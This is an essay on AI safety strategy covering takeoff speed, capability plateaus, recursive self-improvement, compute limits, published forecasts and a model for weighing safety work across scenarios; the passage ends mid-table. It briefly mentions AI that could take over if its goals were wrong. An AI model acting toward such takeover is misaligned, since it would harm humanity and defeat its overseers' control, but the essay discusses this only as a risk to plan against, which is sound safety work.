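# Planning AI safety work when the speed of AI takeoff is uncertain and progress may plateau

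## What do takeoff speed and a capability plateau mean?

Takeoff speed is how quickly artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability across most tasks to ability far beyond it. The term comes from AI safety, the field of research and policy that aims to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm. People in that field have argued for more than a decade about whether takeoff would take days or decades, because its length determines how much time people would have to notice a problem, work on it and agree on a response. In a capability plateau, AI becomes about as capable as people and then improves little for years.

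Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person can do, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best people at nearly all of them. The main reason to think superintelligence might soon follow AGI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which is then even better at that research.

### The three scenarios

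In an essay on AI strategy, Cotton-Barratt and Ord measure takeoff from the first near-human-level AI to AI that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They call a takeoff fast if this takes days to months, and moderate if it takes years to a decade or more.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, like most older writers, call the longer kind "slow", a label that has misled people. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous but very steep. In the forecast it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year. Such progress is gradual, but it would still overturn most working lives within one term of a government.

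Definitions of takeoff speed vary enough that readers have to check them in each text. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, calls a takeoff "slow" if it lasts decades or centuries and "moderate" if it lasts months or years. Davidson's report for the funder Open Philanthropy measures from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, to the point when it could automate 100%. It does so because, it argues, the bigger disagreement is about AI that is still below human level but already has huge effects. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, others object to using clock time at all and would rather measure a takeoff by the work needed to make the systems safe, which is closer to what matters but much harder to measure.

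A plateau is a period of years in which the general ability of the best AI systems stays near human performance. Governments have begun to plan for something similar. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* sorts its futures by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off by that year, and *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, sets out four scenarios for how AI might advance or slow down. These scenarios describe the pace of progress from today, so a slowdown can leave AI well short of human level. In the "Plateau" scenario of the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, AI settles into useful but narrow applications and never becomes general. A plateau near human performance is more dangerous because there are many systems that can do most of what a skilled person can do.

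A plateau can also end. Suppose that AI ability stays near human level for six years and then rises far above it in three months. Measured by total time, this takeoff lasts a little over six years. For someone planning safety work, it is a plateau followed by a fast takeoff, because researchers would have six years to study human-level systems and only three months to study anything stronger.

### Timeline, takeoff speed and economic change

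The timeline is the time until AI reaches a stated level. Takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after it reaches human level. The pace of economic change is how fast output, jobs and daily life respond. People arguing about AI often switch between these without noticing. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists six events that people may mean by "timelines". They include the first system with a particular ability, the first effects in the physical world, and the point after which human decisions no longer alter the outcome.

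Someone can expect very capable AI soon and still expect the world to change slowly afterwards. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas hold roughly this position. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they write that the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening and will continue. But they consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They have also bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

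"Slow" is relative here. An economy growing 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, whereas at roughly the current rate of 2% it grows by about a third. But some AI company leaders talk of annual growth of 10–15% or more, and at 16.6% an economy grows tenfold in 15 years.

Moll and Imas concede that nothing in standard growth theory rules out such rates. If machines can replace labour everywhere, the supply of workers stops limiting output, and a textbook model with innocuous-looking numbers will produce an explosion. Their objection is that several conditions must all hold at once:

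- automation has to spread quickly across the whole economy
- people have to keep spending heavily on the things that machines now make
- there must be buyers for the output and firms willing to invest in producing it
- AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value
- automated research has to make technology itself advance explosively

The condition about spending is the least obvious, so here is an example with invented numbers. If an automated sector accounts for 20% of spending and grows 20% a year, while everything else grows 1%, the whole economy grows 4.8%. If the automated goods then become so cheap that people spend the money they save on nurses, restaurants and land, and the sector's share falls to 10%, growth drops to 2.9%, even though the machines are as good as before. The economist Tyler Cowen makes the related point in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*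 (2025) that less productive sectors tend to take up a growing share of an economy, and that many of them are governmental or subsidised and will be slow to use AI well.

None of this settles how fast AI itself will improve, and a fast takeoff might show up in the growth figures late or not at all. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks readers to imagine that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics in 2028, and then to say how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would bring. On the fast view, as Cotra describes it, AI speeds up AI research and produces vastly superhuman systems within months, while physical technology hardly changes. Centuries of invention then arrive in months, weeks or days. On the slower view, this feedback loop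 needs factories and chip plants as well as software, so the change takes years and has visible effects earlier. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only research that goes modestly faster or keeps its old pace.

Cotra prefers to define takeoff speed by these outward effects, partly because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are slippery words. Her definition helps explain why two people who both expect AGI soon can disagree about much else, but it is less suited to planning. Moll and Imas expect a slow takeoff measured by economic output, but their view is compatible with a fast one measured by what AI systems can do. A finance ministry needs the first measure, while a safety researcher who wants to know how long there will be to study a system before a much stronger one replaces it needs the second.

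### Why long timelines and slow takeoffs tend to go together

Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, but their answers are related. Anything that makes each improvement in AI harder, more expensive or more time-consuming delays human-level AI and also slows progress beyond it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the connection in similar terms.

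Suppose AI must advance ten equal steps to reach human level and ten more to reach superintelligence. Once AI reaches human level, it takes over the research and completes each step five times as fast as human researchers would. If a step takes human researchers three months, human-level AI is two and a half years away and the takeoff lasts six months. If a step takes them a year, human-level AI is ten years away and the takeoff lasts two years. AI speeds up research equally in both cases, so the second takeoff is moderate rather than fast only because the steps are harder.

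Forethought describes a second way that timelines could affect takeoff speed. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, improving chip designs or expanding chip production. Software can improve fastest because nothing physical has to be built, and it is likely to be the first of the three to be fully automated. So software will probably drive the takeoff if human-level AI comes soon, while the slower process of making more chips is more likely to set the pace if it comes late. In a footnote to the post in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also expects slower takeoffs to go with longer timelines.

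Longer timelines tend to go with slower takeoff, but there are exceptions. Present AI may be only one idea short of human level. If the world spent twenty years building chips before someone found that idea, an enormous amount of compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) would already be available to exploit it, and takeoff would be very fast. A deliberate pause is another exception, because it lengthens the timeline without making any step harder.

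Much of the literature compares short timelines with long ones and says less about takeoff speed. Its findings apply to takeoff speed only to the extent that they depend on later takeoffs being slower. The Forethought note compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Some of its reasoning assumes that takeoff is slower in the later worlds, so institutions get more warning and people may have a long period in which to use human-level AI for safety work while it is still under control. That reasoning also applies to a comparison of fast and moderate takeoffs. Other parts depend only on the date. By 2045 the safety field will have had two more decades to grow, and China may have its own advanced chip industry, however long the takeoff then lasts.

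### Where human level lies

Every definition so far uses the phrase "human level", but this doesn't mark a clear point because AI improves unevenly. In 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observes that it did so without the ability to pose powerful new questions or open up new fields (Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). Such a system is far above human level at one part of a mathematician's job and below it at another.

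In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares reaching AGI to hiking into a cloud on a mountain. From the ground, the hikers can see the cloud and talk about what it will be like inside. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens, and at no moment can they agree that they have just entered the cloud, though later they are plainly above it. The idea of being in the cloud was still useful because it led them to rope themselves together and pack cameras. It helped most when they were planning the route and least when they were in the haze. Ord thinks that AI has already reached the haze, and that whether today's systems count as AGI is open to argument.

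How fast a takeoff appears depends on what one counts as human-level AI. Suppose superintelligence arrives at the end of 2030. Someone who thinks AI reached human level in 2026 will record a moderate takeoff of about four years. Someone who requires AI to match experts at virtually everything, and sees that only in the summer of 2030, will record a fast takeoff of a few months, even though both lived through the same events. Cotra notices that forecasters with the very shortest timelines often have a weaker kind of AGI in mind and therefore exaggerate how long the takeoff after it will last. A low bar thus produces a short timeline and a long takeoff, whereas the difficulty of research would lead one to expect short timelines to go with fast takeoffs.

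One remedy is to name narrower milestones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) separates an AI that could replace all of a company's human AI researchers, which it forecasts for 2027, from one that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. Ord's remedy is to plan around consequences, with transformative AI as the threshold. This means AI that changes civilisation: it could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, has left half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Most plans need to produce results before that point, whatever the AI is called.

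### The planning problem

Ord argues in the same Forethought essay that planners very probably will not learn in good time which scenario they face, and that those who wait for certainty are in effect choosing the bluntest and least effective responses, the only ones still available at the last minute. Debate has not narrowed the range of estimates much. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 people with strong forecasting records and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100. Participants exchanged arguments and were rewarded for explaining them well, but the experts' median stayed at 25% and the forecasters' fell from 5% to 2.5%.

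Much of the work people could do on AI safety takes years. Ord allows about five years for a book to have real impact, from planning it to having enough people read it, and new research fields, doctorates and careers in government take at least as long. A fast takeoff that begins in two years would happen before any of these efforts had their full effect. A plateau would give them time to mature, but it would also give the world time to change, so a law or institution designed closely around today's leading companies could become outdated.

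According to the Forethought note on leverage, detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are worth most if little time remains, while outreach to high-school students, support for politicians in junior offices and building a safety community in China are worth more if there are decades. The note compares timelines, but its examples also apply to a plateau because they depend on the time available before the critical period. They apply less well to a moderate takeoff that starts tomorrow, because the available years would come after AI has reached human level, when events are already under way.

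Some work is useful in more than one scenario. Research aimed at an early arrival, for example, also trains people who can turn to other problems if AI comes late. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs the decisive events to come after 2027, or if it assumes they will come in 2027 and has no fallback. Choosing among plans then means estimating how likely each scenario is and, separately, the leverage of a given effort, which is how much good it would do if that scenario came about.

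## How likely are a fast takeoff, a moderate one and a plateau?

Most published forecasts predict when AI will reach some milestone, but not how fast it will improve afterwards. To put odds on a fast takeoff, a moderate one and a plateau, a planner has to combine those dates with measurements of current progress and a model of what happens once AI does AI research. In late 2026, most measurements point towards acceleration. The supply of computing power is still growing fast, but more slowly than in 2023, and companies increasingly borrow to pay for it.

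### Signs of acceleration

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, five points above the previous high. In August, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, had put the level at 161. A rise of 13 points in three months is almost a year's progress at the old rate, but three months is a short period and the index jumps with each big release.

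METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

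There are reasons to discount this. Other analyses of the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the 80%. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models defeats the argument that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. That argument can still be made from public models alone.

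OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the gain may come from better choices of task. Success varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

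Agents are weakest at deciding what to do. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) put the agents' running time at 3.1 working days for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output. METR found a similar gap when it asked models to design new evaluations. Its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

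### Chips and borrowed money

Slower growth in compute is the main reason to expect AI progress to slow. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter now grows 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, a tenfold increase takes 30 months instead of about 15. If past progress came partly from training each generation of models on far more compute than the last, that source of progress should weaken. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected growth in both training compute and the human research workforce to slow, before counting any help from AI.

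Funding may run short before chips do. In late November 2026 the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to risks in the financial system, with the largest cloud companies on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). If lenders lost confidence, data center construction could stop even if the technology were still improving.

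Rising revenue makes a plateau less likely because it pays for more compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in early 2026. Nobody can count on such growth for long. But even at 2.5-fold a year, the supply of new chips is expanding quickly by the standards of any other industry. Slower growth in chips makes a plateau more likely, but it falls far short of showing that one will happen.

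### How the feedback loop works

The software part of recursive self-improvement needs no new chips. If AI finds a way to get the same ability from half the compute, the existing chips can run twice as many copies of the AI to look for the next improvement. Whether this loop speeds up or gradually stops depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

Economists describe this with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

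Suppose r is 2, AI has just taken over the research, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. The next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much work, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes 4.2 months. The following doublings take 3, 2.1 and 1.5 months. In the model, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 21 months. Real software would reach some physical or mathematical limit first, but it might be vastly more capable by then.

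Now suppose r is 0.5. Each doubling needs four times as much work as the last, but the workforce has only doubled, so it takes twice as long. If one doubling takes six months, the next three take one year, two years and four years. Replacing human researchers with AI therefore produces a burst of progress that then slows.

The table shows how long ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain in efficiency, would take if the first took six months.

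| r | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | over 500 years |

The length of a takeoff depends on the starting speed as well as on r, so an r slightly above 1 does not by itself produce a takeoff of days to months. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be a sixth as long, and even an r of 0.8 would produce the thousandfold gain in about two years.

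### What is known about r

The usual way to estimate r is to compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. If efficiency doubled three times in two years while effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) makes this comparison for AI, using the number of human researchers as a stand-in for effort. It finds that software probably improves faster than effort grows, which puts r above 1.

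Davidson and Tom Houlden used a wide range for r in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, one of the better-documented cases outside AI models. Chess engines and language models may differ too much for this estimate to settle the question for AI, but it shows that the returns to software research can fall below the level an explosion needs.

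The value of r could also start above 1 and drop below it as the easier discoveries run out, which would give a period of rapid progress followed by a plateau. How capable AI became before levelling off would then depend on how much room for improvement there was at the start.

### Does the loop need more chips?

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. Past AI progress came as both the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew. An estimate that credits all of that progress to the researchers will overestimate progress in a world where AI labour multiplies but the supply of chips does not.

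Suppose labour and experiment compute matter equally, in the sense that doubling either one alone raises effective research effort by 41%. If r is 1.2 and the stock of chips is fixed, each doubling of efficiency needs 1.78 times as much work as the last. Doubling efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, but that raises effective effort by only 41%, so each doubling takes 26% longer than the one before. Progress slows even though r is above 1. On this assumption, r would have to exceed 2 before software alone could produce an explosion.

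Nobody knows how closely this assumption fits. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, 2025) estimated how easily researchers and compute can replace each other, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of the two as relative costs shifted between 2014 and 2024. On the paper's scale, 0 means that extra labour is useless without extra compute, and anything above 1 means that extra labour can largely make up for a shortage of compute. The basic model gave about 2.6, but the estimate fell to about zero when the model accounted for useful experiments getting bigger as the leading models do. The loop could run on existing chips if the first estimate is right, but not if the second is. The study can't settle which is right, because it covers only four companies and its data come from before AI did much of the research.

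Compute is scarce at OpenAI. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on its Astra model, and the compute going to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. Researchers evidently already had experiments waiting for chips, and OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Eth and Davidson think the limited supply of compute and the months it takes to train each new model are more likely to slow an intelligence explosion than prevent it. Researchers with little compute can choose their experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop failing ones sooner. The AI Futures Project added training time to its forecasting model in 2026 and found that this made very fast takeoffs less likely.

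METR's finding gives a rough idea of how much AI already helps. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) works backwards from a doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If they contribute equally and compute keeps its old pace, software must advance three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in producing software advances, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. AI has also used up the easier ideas faster than before, which raises the speed-up needed today, and Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic staff put their own speed-up at about twelvefold.

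This number is startling, but the calculation magnifies any error in its inputs. With the 1.4 that METR gets when it includes other developers, the same arithmetic gives a little over threefold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, written before METR's report, gave a guess of about 1.55 for the labour speed-up and called a fourfold speed-up very unlikely. It also said that evidence of a fourfold speed-up would cut the expected wait for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from four years to about 1.3. If Cotra is even roughly right, we now have that evidence.

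### Ord's doubts and the mathematics of autumn 2026

In July 2026 Toby Ord argued that AI doing AI research would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he still found one credible. He thought progress might flatten as problems grow more complex or approach fundamental limits, even if AI can replace every kind of human researcher. He also thought recent leaps relied too heavily on tasks with checkable answers. A model can attempt a proof or a program thousands of times and learn from each success, but nobody can run a business or choose a research direction thousands of times to see what works. Finally, he thought advanced AI might need a few rare ideas as deep as neural networks, and he had seen no sign that AI could produce them.

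Results over the following months severely tested these views. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reported that in October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of a method for solving a standard logic problem far faster than most computer scientists had thought possible. OpenAI's AI then proved exactly how fast large matrices can be multiplied, a question on which researchers had made slow progress for decades.

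These results are evidence against the view that difficulty alone will soon stop AI, because within weeks of each other, AI solved problems that generations of specialists had failed to solve. The results also weaken the claim that AI only recombines what it has read, since the logic result overturned a belief on which much of the field had built. However, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence that AI finds new approaches on its own.

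Ord's point about checkable answers holds up much better, because few things can be checked as conclusively as a proof. Checking proofs still takes effort. The day after OpenAI released a batch of mathematical results in October, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. In work with no formal test, similar mistakes could go uncorrected for months. The autumn's results also did little to answer Ord and Patel's point that AI has yet to pose important new questions or open up new fields.

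So the disagreement is about how much of AI research resembles proving a theorem, and people who expect a fast takeoff think a great deal of it does. An AI agent can run an experiment to find out whether a change to a training method lets a model reach the same score with less compute. This makes AI research easier to automate than most jobs, and a system that could do only that might still improve itself very quickly. They can also point to early signs of research judgement in AI systems. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, though these tasks also had checkable outcomes. People interviewed by OpenAI said that humans came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that its coding agent had helped generate key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

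The other reply is that nobody has yet found the obstacle. *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, considers limited compute, dependence on human skills and the rising difficulty of new ideas, and concludes that none would definitely stop the loop. METR's team looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic in 2026 and saw none that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is stronger than Aschenbrenner's argument because it rests on inside data, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, and because it looks only a year ahead, it is better evidence against a plateau in 2027 than against one in 2030.

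Ord also doubts that a system which became superintelligent inside a data centre could transform the world immediately. He compares it to a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run a large company, and guesses that gaining it might take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. The need for experience would delay the effects of a fast takeoff without slowing the takeoff, but it offers little protection against systems that need only a few abilities, such as hacking, to do great harm.

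### Plateaus announced too early

Commentators have announced a plateau before. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many people found it disappointing, and Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* But measurements at the time showed no slowdown. METR tracks the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take humans. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt noted in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this length was doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically. Progress had been somewhat faster than usual, but without the very large jump that some people, including Greenblatt, had thought possible.

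Three months later, new models appeared that could suddenly do much harder coding, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would manage tasks of about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the new model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the test.

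People who expected faster progress have been wrong too. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated in February 2026 that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and later raised the figure to 75%. Both kinds of error came from reading too much into a few months of releases. A plateau could still come, but the past false alarms show that a disappointing model is poor evidence of one.

### Published forecasts

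The following forecasts, all from 2026 except Erdil's, use different milestones, so their dates are only loosely comparable.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Middle estimate | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | not given |
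| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI that could replace a company's human AI researchers | likely in 2027 | not given |

Ord's and Kokotajlo's probability distributions for the arrival of transformative AI both peak in the next few years and have a long tail, and they overlap much more than their middle estimates suggest. In the Forethought essay that presents both, Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next, with the rest after that.

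The newest forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues, who changed their minds because of METR's report. If progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times its old rate and AI accounts for four fifths of the increase, AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. That puts the company five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August Kokotajlo, the boldest of the group, had given only a 50% chance that AI could replace a company's researchers before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and it relies heavily on one partly redacted study of one company. But the group had already brought its dates forward once in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace all of a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

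Part of the August forecast is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was itself doubling every five months, and that AI could replace the programmers when it made them 20 times as fast. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so AI could replace the programmers in the spring of 2028. If the gain doubled every ten months instead, the date would be early 2030, so a modest disagreement about current trends changes the forecast by nearly two years.

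Estimates of takeoff speed are rarer. Davidson and Houlden gave about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, the software loop would produce more than three years of progress, at the recent pace, in less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. On their figures, a takeoff of under a year is more likely than not if going from human level to far beyond it requires three years of progress at the recent pace, and has a one in five chance if it requires ten. Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gives a one in four chance that delays that models tend to miss will stretch the step from automated programming to expert-level AI to six months or more. He also thinks a takeoff of five years or more becomes quite unlikely once AI can speed up the design and production of chips.

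There is even less evidence about how likely a plateau near human performance is. Halstead leaves a 20% chance that AI still cannot replace a company's programmers by January 2035, but that figure includes every kind of slow progress and excludes the case where AI reaches human level soon and then levels off. The wide range for r and the contradictory results on compute are consistent with all three scenarios, and a probability below about 10% for any of them would be hard to defend on present evidence. METR's report and the autumn's mathematical results have raised the odds of a fast takeoff. The odds of a plateau depend mostly on whether AI learns to judge research ideas that it cannot quickly test, and on whether investors keep paying for chips while it is learning.

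## How can the value of work be compared across scenarios?

The value of work aimed at a scenario is the scenario's probability multiplied by the work's marginal effect in it, which is the difference one more unit of work makes given everything others will do. Suppose a fast takeoff has a 20% chance, and a year of research aimed at it would cut the risk of catastrophe in that scenario by 0.05 percentage points. That year lowers the overall risk by 0.01 points. If a moderate takeoff has a 50% chance, and a year of research aimed at it would cut the risk in that scenario by 0.01 points, the overall risk falls by 0.005 points. The fast takeoff is the better target in this example, although it is less than half as likely.

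The most detailed use of this formula for AI safety is *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), a report from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. It counts every averted catastrophe as equally valuable, whereas Forethought also considers how good the future would be afterwards.

Forecasts give some guidance on the probability of each scenario. The marginal effects of work are harder to estimate because nobody knows how much work it would take to make superhuman AI safe. Cotton-Barratt starts from that ignorance and asks what it implies.

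### Why extra effort helps less as the total grows

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a certain amount of work solves a problem and that anything less achieves nothing. Under this assumption, an extra year of work matters only if the total would otherwise have fallen just short.

For some problems, people don't know how much effort is needed, even to within a factor of ten. The post's rough test for this level of uncertainty is that no tenfold range has more than a 30% chance of containing the true difficulty. A planner this uncertain can treat each doubling of effort as equally likely to solve the problem, at least across the plausible range.

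Suppose AI safety will take somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years (invented numbers), and each of the four tenfold steps in that range has a 25% chance of containing the amount needed. A total of 10,000 researcher-years then gives a 50% chance of success, and 100,000 gives 75%. Going from 100 to 10,000 adds 50 percentage points for 9,900 researcher-years of work, but adding the next 25 points requires another 90,000.

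In general, if the plausible range runs from *a* to *b* and the total effort is *R*, the chance of success is ln(*R*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*). One more unit of work adds 1 / (*R* × ln(*b*/*a*)) to that chance, so its marginal effect is proportional to 1/*R*. In the example, one more researcher-year adds about 0.001 percentage points if the total will be 10,000, and a tenth of that if the total will be 100,000.

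*R* includes all the work that people will do before the scenario requires a solution. Using the current size of the field instead makes current work look more valuable than it is. If 500 people work on a problem now but 50,000 will join them before the deadline, an extra year of work today adds little to the total, unless it also changes what the others do.

Whole research fields seem to behave similarly. Cotton-Barratt notes that the United States has approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate while the resources going into finding them grew exponentially, as logarithmic returns would predict. The theoretical explanation is that the problems in a field vary enormously in difficulty, so once researchers have solved the easy ones, each further success takes far more effort. *better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* objects that this explanation largely assumes its conclusion, because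 it doesn't explain why the difficulties vary so much.

The rule fails when people know something about a problem's structure. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a COVID vaccine. Raising spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have produced and distributed one, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion made a real difference. Some safety work may be like this. If protecting AI companies from theft by foreign governments has a high minimum cost, the first few million dollars achieve nothing in a scenario too short for anyone to spend the full amount.

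Another commenter looked for ways to fund adaptation to extreme heat but found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to spend the money. A scenario can likewise receive little work because nobody has found anything useful to do about it. In that case, more work may achieve little, and 1/*R* overstates its value.

### Cotton-Barratt's two models

The 2015 report compares an "AI soon" scenario, in which roughly human-level AI arrives by 2035, with an "AI later" scenario, in which it arrives between 2035 and 2085. These scenarios differ in timeline rather than takeoff speed, but the method works for any pair of scenarios that will receive different amounts of work.

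One model looks only at the direct effect of the work and assumes that research today has no influence on how much others do. The value of work on AI soon, relative to AI later, is then the product of three ratios:

- how likely AI soon is compared with AI later
- how relevant today's work would be to each problem
- how much total work AI later will receive compared with AI soon

The relevance ratio corrects for what Cotton-Barratt calls nearsightedness. Researchers can make better guesses about AI that arrives in ten years than in fifty, so more of their work on the nearer problem will turn out to be useful.

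The other model assumes that work leads to more work, for example because papers attract students who then write papers. Suppose people have done 100 researcher-years of work on scenarios where AI comes soon and 300 on scenarios where it comes later. One more researcher-year increases the first total by 1% and the second by a third of a percent. If both fields keep growing exponentially, those percentage increases last until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase adds the same chance of success whether the final total is a thousand researcher-years or a million. The value of an extra year therefore depends on how much work people have already done, not on the size of the future workforce.

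Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the estimates. They discussed the probabilities before answering but not the other inputs.

| Input | Number of estimates | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, soon compared with later | 8 | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
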